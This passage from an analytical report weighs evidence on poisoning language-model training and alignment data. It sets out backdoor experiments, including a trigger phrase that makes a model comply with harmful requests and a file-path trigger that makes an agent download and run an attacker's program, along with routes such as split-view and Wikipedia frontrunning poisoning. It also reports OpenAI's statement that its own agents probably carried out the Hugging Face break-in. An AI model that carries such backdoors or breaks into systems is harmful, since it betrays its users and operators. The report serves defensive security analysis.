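The agencies recommend ten general practices, including secure deletion and access controls. The practices most relevant to poisoning concern the history and integrity of data. A provenance record logs where each item came from and what happened to it, and a digital signature shows who approved a version of a dataset. They also recommend hashes, as NIST does, and filters that remove statistically unusual records before training.

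How much these would help depends on how the attacker got in:

| Control | Old page changed after a dataset listed it | New page that was misleading from the start | Dishonest comparisons from a hired rater | Stored data altered by an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Helps to trace it later | Helps to trace it later | Helps to trace them later | Helps if the log is intact |
| Hash of the original | Catches it | Misses it | Misses them | Catches it |
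| Digital signature | Catches it if the publisher signed the original | Misses it | Misses them, but identifies the rater | Catches it unless the intruder has a signing key |
| Anomaly filter | Catches it if it looks unusual | Catches it if it looks unusual | Catches them if they look unusual | Catches it if it looks unusual |

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the joint guidance of March 2026, notes that verification compares data with its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. A hash would have stopped the Quillnet attacker only because he changed an old page. If he had started a new tutorial site and waited for a crawler, the hash would have matched.

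The May 2025 guidance mentions alignment data most clearly in its advice on signatures, where NSA and its partners recommend signing the data used in fine-tuning, alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback and any other process that changes a model's parameters after pretraining. A dishonest rater could still sign bad comparisons, but if someone became suspicious, the developer could use the signatures to find and remove everything that rater had contributed.

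For crawled data, which has no original to hash, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. Suppose a developer keeps a piece of code only if it appears on at least ten sites. This makes the attack harder, because the Quillnet attacker would need ten sites instead of one. But if only four honest tutorials cover Quillnet, the developer would discard those too, and the model would learn nothing about the library.

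The agencies' suggestion to dilute poisoned data also now looks doubtful. They recommend that, when poisoned samples are few, organisations add clean data until it outnumbers them and the model "forgets" them. If a collection has 250 poisoned documents, increasing the clean ones from 1 million to 100 million cuts the poisoned share from about 0.025% to 0.00025%, which should help if the effect depends on the share. But in the 250-document experiment, which appeared after this guidance, the effect seemed to depend on the number of poisoned documents and not on the size of the collection. If that holds more widely, dilution is a poor defence against backdoors.

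### How do the other documents compare?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA jointly published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* on 26 November 2023. According to CISA (2023), 23 organisations added their names in support. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation, but they don't rank attacks.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the supply chain guidance on 16 October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US joined a revised version, which NCSC-NZ released on 6 March 2026.

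Unlike these advice documents, threat assessments report what an agency has observed or learned from others. Two of them deal with AI. *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, summarises threats in 2025 involving generative AI. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), is the annual report of the EU's cybersecurity agency and covers threats of all kinds.

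| Document | Date | Does it rank risks? | Where poisoning appears | Evidence about poisoning | Alignment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC guidelines | November 2023 | No | Introduction, as an example of an attack | No specific study or incident | User feedback is part of the definition |
| NSA data guidance | May 2025 | No | Data supply chain and modified data | One experimental study, plus reviews | Named in the advice on signatures |
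| Boutemeur and colleagues, for ENISA | October 2025 | It counts incidents, but not poisoning | Summary and section on AI | Reports of malicious models | Absent from the section on AI |
| ANSSI threat summary | February 2026 | No | Attacks on AI systems | One experiment; no known incident | Not mentioned |
| NCSC-NZ supply chain guidance | March 2026 | No | Risks to data | A claim of real attacks, with no named case | Absent from the section on data |

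The agencies explicitly leave organisations to choose their priorities through their own risk assessments, and the order in which an agency mentions threats is probably not a ranking. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2024 guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, puts data poisoning first among "some common AI related threats". The later supply chain guidance, which the centre also led, puts poisoning after low-quality or biased data. This change more likely reflects a different arrangement of the material than a new judgement that careless data collection is worse than sabotage.

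The 2023 guidelines contain one rule about priority. The agencies advise treating AI security risks as critical where a compromise could cause serious physical or reputational damage, major disruption, legal trouble or a leak of sensitive information. Priority under this rule depends only on severity, so a hospital should treat a poisoned diagnostic model as a critical risk even if such an attack is very unlikely.

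The guidelines also cover alignment data better than their date might suggest. They define data poisoning as corrupting "the training data or user feedback". They advise developers to check feedback before using it and to document the sources of fine-tuning data and human feedback.

NCSC and its partners cite nothing specific to support their warning about poisoning. Their notes refer to research on stealing models and reconstructing training data, and to a working example of malicious code in a model file. Seventeen outside organisations contributed, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Some of them may have known of unpublished poisoning attempts, but readers can't tell from the guidelines whether they did.

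The UK agency's other main document on the subject, NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, does not specifically cover reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The agency warns that reinforcement learning probably needs additional precautions, so a developer who relies on the principles would need other advice about protecting the feedback process.

In the March 2026 guidance, the agencies distinguish between attacks more carefully than OWASP does. They discuss data poisoning, model poisoning and malware in model files under separate headings. However, they also write that attackers can use poisoned data for indirect prompt injection, which is a separate attack under the definitions used here.

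The revision added advice to quarantine outside data and test it before use, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The agencies recommend isolated storage and automated scans for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. This should work fairly well against malware. It would do less against a plausible but wrong tutorial, because quarantine only gives an organisation time to inspect the data, and a scanner can only find what it is designed to detect. The agencies consider prevention often more effective than detection for data risks.

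The agencies' documents rely on one another, so they support each other less than their number suggests. The NSA and its partners cite the 2023 guidelines, and so does ANSSI in a separate risk analysis. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists those guidelines and the NCSC's principles among its references. In March 2026, the agencies also told organisations that use language models to consult OWASP's Top 10. The repeated warnings are good evidence that governments agree on sensible precautions, but they shouldn't count as separate observations of an attack.

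### Are attackers "already poisoning AI training data"?

The supply chain guidance contains the strongest claim in any of these documents. In a short case-study box, NCSC-NZ and its partners write that attackers are "already poisoning AI training data" and that joint reporting has confirmed it. They add that other research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims.

The joint reporting is apparently the May 2025 guidance, since the agencies link to the Australian page on AI data security. But that guidance doesn't confirm the claim. Its closest statement is a general one about malicious actors who "employ data poisoning", and its only experimental evidence on poisoning comes from researchers. Somebody seems to have mistaken an explanation of how the attack works for a report that such attacks had happened.

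The agencies of the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand worked on both documents, and they may know of cases they can't make public. If so, readers would have to take the claim on the agencies' word, and citing the May 2025 guidance would add no support.

The "other research" is harder to assess because the agencies don't name it. If it was a survey, the results would depend heavily on what respondents understood by poisoning. A company that had downloaded a model containing malware might well count itself as a victim, particularly if its security team used OWASP's definition. The guidance also covers all kinds of machine learning, so the claim would be true even if the only poisoned systems were a few spam filters. The claim is therefore weak evidence that anyone has poisoned a language model.

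### What have ANSSI and ENISA observed?

On 4 February 2026, ANSSI wrote that no incident had been brought to its attention so far, but that there was a risk of a malicious actor manipulating or modifying a generative model's training data. It said the consequences could include sabotage of working systems, and cited the 250-document experiment to show that poisoning is possible.

ANSSI gave examples of other security incidents in the same document. It reported that criminals stole more than 100,000 ChatGPT user accounts between 2022 and 2023, and that Samsung employees gave the chatbot sensitive information about semiconductors. It also described the use of slopsquatting, in which attackers publish malicious software packages under names that AI models have invented. ANSSI would probably have included a clear case of poisoning if it had known of one that it could publish.

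Still, the statement is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. Suppose that ten had taken place, and that each independently had a 5% chance of coming to ANSSI's attention. The chance that it would have heard of none is

(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each had a 50% chance, the figure would be about 0.001, and ANSSI's silence would be much more informative. The numbers are invented, and the true chance may well be low, because a developer would have to notice the poisoning first and most of the largest developers are outside France. Elsewhere in the document, ANSSI wrote that it knew of no cyberattack using AI against a French target, though it described many groups abroad that use AI in their attacks.

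ANSSI also warned that AI-generated falsehoods on the internet could pollute training data without any attack. The concern is reasonable, but most of this pollution isn't poisoning in the sense used here, because the people publishing the falsehoods aren't trying to change a model. Because models can pick up falsehoods this way, a model repeating a false claim is poor evidence of an attack.

In 2025, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise with companies and AI specialists, based on two scenarios in which someone compromises the AI supply chain, and published the lessons (ANSSI, 2025). Such an exercise tests how people respond once they are told that an attack has happened. It doesn't test whether the attack would work, so it is neither a demonstration in the sense used here nor an incident.

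ENISA's evidence is broader. Boutemeur and colleagues analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, mostly from public reports. Their summary lists "model poisoning techniques" among the methods adversaries use to become more effective, which sounds as if they had observed poisoning in use. In the section on AI, they describe attackers reportedly using poisoned models on hosting sites, and packages on a public Python registry, to distribute software with hidden malicious functions. This is malware distribution, and the section describes no case in which someone tampered with a language model's training data.

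The summary seems loosely worded in general. It says AI-supported phishing made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide, whereas the section on AI says that over 80% of phishing emails in a six-month period used AI to some extent. Phishing emails are only one kind of social engineering, so these are different claims. The section on AI is therefore a better guide than the summary to what ENISA found about poisoning.

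In that section, Boutemeur and colleagues write that, on public evidence, people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. They cite researchers' proofs of concept for subverting a model's intended function. This is about as close as any of these agencies comes to comparing likelihoods, but both categories are very broad and neither is specific to poisoning. ENISA's announcement of the report, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, adds that attacks on the AI supply chain are rising. Those attacks include malicious packages and models, so they could rise without any datasets being poisoned.

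The incident data would probably miss poisoning. About 77% of the recorded incidents were denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers overload a website and often boast about it. Boutemeur and colleagues warn that reports of espionage typically come out six months to more than four years after the event. A carefully hidden backdoor would be more like espionage, so ENISA might not hear of one planted in early 2025 until 2029 or later.

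### What does the EU AI Act require?

Most of the agencies' advice is voluntary, but poisoning also appears in binding law. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, the systems must have, "where appropriate", technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data.

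The same provision covers tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It doesn't rank them or prescribe particular defences such as hashes or signatures. A general-purpose language model is not automatically a high-risk system, but a company that builds one into a recruitment tool may have to show how it has dealt with poisoning. If the company didn't train the model, what it can show will depend largely on what the developer is willing to disclose.

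The article is not evidence that poisoning is common. The qualification "where appropriate" leaves each provider to judge how much protection its system needs. To judge that, the provider would need an estimate of how likely poisoning is, which the Act does not provide.

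## Which experiments support the warnings, and how far do they reach?

Experiments leave little doubt that training-data poisoning can work in a laboratory. Researchers have used as few as 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and in October 2026 researchers reported a more dangerous backdoor that survived later training on clean data. But in all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. The evidence on whether an outsider could have put it there comes from separate measurements and simulations.

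### Can an outsider reach the data?

Most early research assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption on ten image datasets, most of them with captions. Each dataset is a list of web addresses from which users have to download the images.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys a lapsed domain that is still on the list. With these datasets, the attacker could replace an image but not its caption, because the list itself contains the captions.

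Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. To find out whether anyone still used the datasets, they bought six domains from each and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

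Frontrunning poisoning depends on making a malicious edit just before a page is copied. Wikipedia doesn't let crawlers copy its live site, so developers use its official snapshots, which start on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer reversed it soon after the article was copied.

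About a third of reversals on the English Wikipedia took more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined such delays with the errors in their predictions to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, the figure that the NSA's joint guidance repeats. The figure was higher for most of the other languages they examined. They made no edits, and they expected limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

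NIST, OWASP's 2025 entry and MITRE ATLAS draw on the same work by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that attackers could gain access to training data but did not compromise a language model. The only model the researchers poisoned, using a local copy of LAION-400M, matches images with captions. By altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made it misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

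The $60 price is also partly out of date. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, which stop the attack if the person downloading checks them. But websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, and a strict check rejects those images too. Of the 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a strict check would have discarded more than 60% of them.

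Most of the text that language models learn from comes from broad crawls of the web, rather than from lists of images or Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in a training collection. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies, and ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset.

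About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters. So for a randomly chosen page,

P(inclusion) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the collection would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages, which an automated program could do. The attacker may need fewer attempts, because they could skip pages without comment sections. On the same figures, 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 posts would then be enough if the crawler later visited all the targeted pages.

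In other respects the estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they didn't measure how many posts moderators or spam filters would have stopped. Other developers may also filter more strictly. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents.

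Graf and colleagues also considered poisoning through paid advertisements, which put an outsider's text on thousands of pages at once. This would have failed entirely, because the crawl they used saves each page before its advertisements load.

### How many documents does it take?

Until 2025, researchers usually described the attacker's task as a percentage. If an attacker needs a share s of a collection of D tokens, and each poisoned document has L tokens, the number of documents is

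N = sD / L.

Earlier experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training data. With documents of 1,680 tokens, that share is about 7,000 documents for a model trained on 12 billion tokens, about 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion, and about 6.5 million for the 11 trillion tokens that a very large model may need. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, large models are safer because hardly anyone could plant that many documents.

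*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack hardly changed as the training dataset grew. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw far more clean data. Some models of the two smallest sizes got half or twice that amount.

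Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. Perplexity is high for text that looks random, and they counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size.

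The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, for the smallest model, but the results were much the same.

The researchers also varied the amount of clean data while keeping the model the same. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Larger models may learn more from each document, which could partly explain why extra clean data didn't help in the comparison across model sizes, but it can't explain this result from a single model.

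If the finding holds for the largest models, an attacker has more places to plant a document as the collection grows, but the work required stays about the same. That would make poisoning a much more plausible threat to large developers, so ANSSI had good reason to cite the experiment. The NSA's guidance and the 2025 editions of OWASP's list and NIST's taxonomy all came out before the experiment did.

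The behaviour was deliberately simple, however. Gibberish is easy to measure straight after pretraining, but it makes a model less useful rather than leaking information to an attacker. Souly and colleagues got similar results with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, but they write that they explored "a narrow subset of backdoors" and don't know whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They also didn't put the models through realistic instruction and safety training, so they say they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks".

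Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, which can defeat the gibberish attack behind the 250-document figure. When Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting on several kinds of poison, it removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

### False medical claims

An experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 poisoned training data with false medical claims and used no trigger. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team altered copies of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation, then substituted it for 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three medical topics. Models trained on the altered text gave more harmful answers on that topic and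 on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

The team then replaced only 0.001% of the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. That figure includes mistakes a clean model would also make. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm at this level of poisoning as significant, and reports that standard medical tests failed to distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

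The NYU Langone team trained its own models on altered copies of a public dataset and did not insert anything into OpenAI's or Meta's training data. NYU Langone's summary could mislead readers about this because it names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets.

A share of 0.001% is 110 million tokens in a collection of 11 trillion. If a fixed number of false articles is enough, as with the gibberish backdoor, a real attacker might need far fewer tokens. But the constant-number finding may not carry over, because true medical claims in the rest of the collection contradict the false ones, while nothing in the clean data contradicts an invented trigger. Neither the NSA nor ANSSI cites the medical study.

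### Does the poison survive later training?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one of the complex behaviours that Souly and colleagues had left open. They targeted an agent, here a model that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. Since the attacker can change that program at any time, planting the backdoor successfully once would give them lasting control over what it does.

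The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 short documents. They then used instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of Japanese punctuation, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the malicious command.

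| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For these percentages, Hu and colleagues gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each try, then 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, which gives p ≈ 0.08. Prompts surely differed, so the true average was at least 8% and may have been much higher. Counting this way is reasonable for an attacker who can wait for one success among many users, but 92.7% is too high as an estimate of how often the command appears when the trigger is present.

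The control results are convincing. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries, and agents trained on clean data never produced it. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who tested only for ability would have found nothing wrong.

The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poison. Imitation conversations, in which a user's message contained the file path and the assistant replied with the command, succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model. The 92.7% success rate came from ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on software changes, that stated the rule as a fact. Such documents are harder to filter out. The result also makes the Quillnet tutorial seem a more plausible vehicle than a page of fake chatbot transcripts.

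The backdoor was very weak with less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison produced the command slightly less often, on 0.8% of prompts. These runs used the rare string as the trigger. Hu and colleagues didn't test the much more effective file-path trigger with so few documents, so the 92.7% figure and the 2,500 documents come from different attacks, and quoting them together would be misleading.

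Hu and colleagues also mixed their poison into a dataset that others had already filtered, so the poison itself never went through the filters.

Graf and colleagues got a less alarming result when they trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned comments to try to make them favour one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning on clean data reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. In the smallest model, the gap fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4.

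Larger models kept more of the poison in Hu and colleagues' study but less in Graf and colleagues' study. The documents may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues wrote hundreds of thousands of varied ones, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts in each experiment, which may have taught the models particular wording that later training easily displaced. Another possible explanation is that one study planted a hidden command and the other a general preference. Both explanations are guesses, and the largest model in either study is tiny compared with commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great at commercial scale, but a trend across three small models is weak support for that.

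### What share of the alignment data must an attacker control?

Most studies of alignment data still report the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the dataset. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in preference data, reports that earlier attacks needed to poison 1–5% of the data. The best recent evidence suggests that the amount needed depends on which dataset the attacker can reach and what the developer does next.

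In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on poisoned instruction examples, poisoned preference comparisons, or both. The instruction data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that paired a harmful request with a refusal. In the poisoned examples, the request ended with the trigger "I need an honest answer, no games." and the response complied. In the poisoned comparisons, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger was present.

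They used two methods of preference training: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses one. Rows two to four below come from the smallest model.

| Poisoned data | Amount | Success when the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | 2% | Over 90% at first; near zero after clean DPO or PPO |
| Comparisons for DPO | 2% | 100% |
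| Refusal examples and comparisons for DPO | 0.5% and 1% | Close to 100% |
| Comparisons for the reward model and PPO | 5% | Negligible |
| Refusal examples and comparisons for the reward model and PPO | 2% and 5% | The backdoor works again |

Two percent of the refusal examples is only 90 examples, under 0.4% of all the instruction data, and 0.5% is about 22. A developer who tested each stage separately could easily conclude that the poisoned instructions had done no lasting harm and that the reward model was safe, even though the two together would produce a working backdoor.

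Clean preference training disabled Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor but left the one planted by Hu and colleagues almost untouched. This is probably because the comparisons taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made it stop doing. Such data has little to do with running commands, the behaviour that Hu and colleagues' backdoor triggers. Later training seems to work well against poison only if it happens to exercise the poisoned behaviour.

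*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the comparisons favoured answers with a negative view of AI. After DPO training, the two models ranked the attacker's answer higher in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but they expressed the negative view much less reliably in their own answers.

The paper suggests an explanation that follows from how DPO works. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training increases

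log [π(A) / π₀(A)] − log [π(B) / π₀(B)],

where π is the probability the model gives to an answer and π₀ is the probability before this stage. Only the difference counts. Suppose the model starts with a chance of one in a million of writing A and one in a thousand of writing B. Training could push B down to one in a hundred million and leave A where it was. The model would then rank A above B, as the attacker wanted, and still almost never write it.

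These results don't make clear how the effect grows with the share of poisoned data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a set of tests for poisoned comparisons, found a log-linear relationship. If this means that the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 1% to 2% adds as much as going from 5% to 10%, and the first few poisoned records add the most.

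None of these experiments shows how an attacker would get poisoned records into the training data. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, but say its feasibility is "less well studied" than that of poisoning the web. A contractor who writes both prompts and answers could plant a trigger fairly easily, but one who only chooses between two finished answers would have to use a trigger that some prompts already contained. Poisoning two percent of the comparisons could take two dishonest raters in a hundred, or far more if several people judge each pair.

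### Would anyone choose this route?

Poisoning pretraining data is slow because the attacker has to wait for a crawl, then for a developer to train and release a model. The attacker may not learn until then whether the poison got into the training data. Attackers can test the attack on a small model of their own, but Hu and colleagues found that the outcome can change a lot with the model's size and the wording of the documents.

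Prompt injection is often a quicker alternative to the rare-string backdoor. To use the backdoor, an attacker must place the string where the agent will read it, and anyone who can do that can place a prompt injection there instead, without poisoning anything months in advance. The backdoor is worth the trouble only if the agent would resist an ordinary injection. This argument doesn't apply to the file-path trigger, which the victim supplies. An attacker who wanted to reach one company, but couldn't place any text where its agents would read it, would have a reason to prefer poisoning.

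Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used split-view poisoning. They searched two of the image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one dataset they found a single such domain, which a speculator had bought and was using to show advertisements. In the other, they checked a few thousand of the domains with altered images, and none looked malicious. Their last download was in August 2022, before their work made the method widely known.

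## What do incident and vulnerability records show about poisoning?

Public records describe many software flaws and malicious files, but they contain very little evidence that anyone has poisoned the training data of a modern language model. The strongest candidate is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites whose pages have entered a common source of training text. Chatbots can also find those pages by searching the web, so it is unclear whether any model has learned from them. No well-documented case involves alignment data. But a successful attack would probably never appear in these records, so they are a poor guide to how often poisoning happens.

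### Seven advisories in a hundred

A security advisory warns users about a software flaw. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues collected 295 advisories that appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 and mentioned language models or related tools. They excluded 35 whose affected packages had little to do with language models, then randomly sampled 100 of the other 260. Two of the researchers labelled each advisory in the sample with one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list.

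| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| **Data and model poisoning** | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The seven advisories under poisoning describe software vulnerabilities, not seven poisoned models. Shifat and colleagues report that they mainly affect components used for retrieval. The most common underlying flaw, found in four of the seven, is unsafe deserialization, which malicious pickle files exploit. An attacker might use such a flaw to alter a model or its documents, but could just as well use it to steal passwords.

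The count of seven is also fairly uncertain. The researchers defined the category as the manipulation of "training or embedding data", so it covers both training and retrieval, as OWASP's does. Other annotators could reasonably have moved several of the seven to the entry on vectors and embeddings, which got only one. The two annotators agreed well overall (Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, was 0.76), but that figure is for all categories combined. With so few cases under poisoning, two or three different decisions would change the count a lot.

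Even a perfectly labelled advisory records a weakness rather than an attack, so advisories can't show how many poisoning attacks have occurred. They also miss attacks that don't exploit a software flaw, such as planting a misleading web page.

Misinformation had a count of zero among GitHub's advisories, but it ranked near the top in the records behind OWASP's 2026 list, which included a database of harms. A chatbot's false answer can harm someone without any flaw in a package, so it belongs in a database of harms and not among GitHub's advisories. Poisoning's rank must likewise depend heavily on which databases are counted.

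### Collections that mix attacks with research

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI systems. It may be the database of harms that OWASP used, which Help Net Security doesn't name.

A newer collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, had 7,725 entries when its compiler announced it, 11 more than the 7,714 records OWASP started with. Each entry is also labeled with OWASP's 2025 categories and MITRE ATLAS techniques. The similarity suggests that the two collections share material, but this is unconfirmed.

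If OWASP drew on this index when it compared incident records with the vote, it could have counted laboratory experiments as incidents, because the index covers "real-world and research incidents". The index also grades its entries as curated, reviewed or "auto", and "auto" presumably means that no person has checked the labels. The number of entries under OWASP's poisoning category is therefore a very unreliable count of attacks. To get a better count, someone would have to exclude the research entries, read the rest and record whether each attacker changed training data, weights, a stored document or a program.

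Shorter lists by specialists have the same problem. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four "real-world" case studies and concludes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Two of the four are Tay and the Pravda network. The other two are research. One is the work on Wikipedia and the LAION image datasets by Carlini and colleagues, who edited no live Wikipedia pages, and the other is a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

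OWASP also publishes quarterly round-ups of selected exploits. It describes the six cases for April to June 2026 as involving AI integrations, coding tools and browser agents. This is only slight evidence about poisoning, because the editors chose the cases to illustrate current problems, not to count incidents.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Most of the recent attacks through Hugging Face used malware. In May 2026, HiddenLayer found password-stealing software in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The attack did not depend on the model's quality and would have worked without a model.

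The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads, but HiddenLayer described that figure as "likely artificially inflated" in an earlier version of its report. The figure doesn't show how many victims there were, much less how many models were poisoned.

The Next Web, in *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), reports hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a repository of add-ons for AI agents. Some of them "open backdoors" in the ordinary computer-security sense of hidden ways into a machine, not hidden behaviour in a model. Counting poisoned models by searching incident records for "backdoor" would therefore include a lot of ordinary malware.

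The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is easier to mistake for poisoning because the attacker used a dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two ways the dataset made the company's machines run code, through a loader that accepted code from elsewhere and through a template hidden in a configuration file. Drawing on a later timeline, Elastic, a security software company, adds that the attacker first used a dataset file to read other files on the machine. The attacker then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. In August, OpenAI reported that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

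Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. This is slightly weaker than its statement that its own software packages were "verified clean". An intruder with that much access might have been able to alter data that many developers use to train models. The incident is therefore some evidence that attackers can reach stored training data, but not that they have poisoned it.

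### Gmail's spam filter

The mass mailings to Gmail that Vassilev and colleagues describe were training-data poisoning. Spammers are motivated by the money they earn from messages that get through, and they can quickly check whether the attack has worked by sending mail to their own accounts. Someone who plants a web page for a future language model has to wait, perhaps for a year or more, to find out.

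The attack on Gmail's filter that Vassilev and colleagues describe used the messages themselves. Gmail's users can also mark a message as spam or not spam, so a spammer with enough accounts could supply dishonest labels too, which would be the closest older parallel to poisoned ratings of a chatbot's answers. The filter also differs from a language model in that it sorts text instead of writing it. Like the VirusTotal case, the Gmail attack is good evidence that criminals will poison a system when they can profit from doing so, but much weaker evidence about language models.

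### Did chatbots learn from the Pravda network or look it up?

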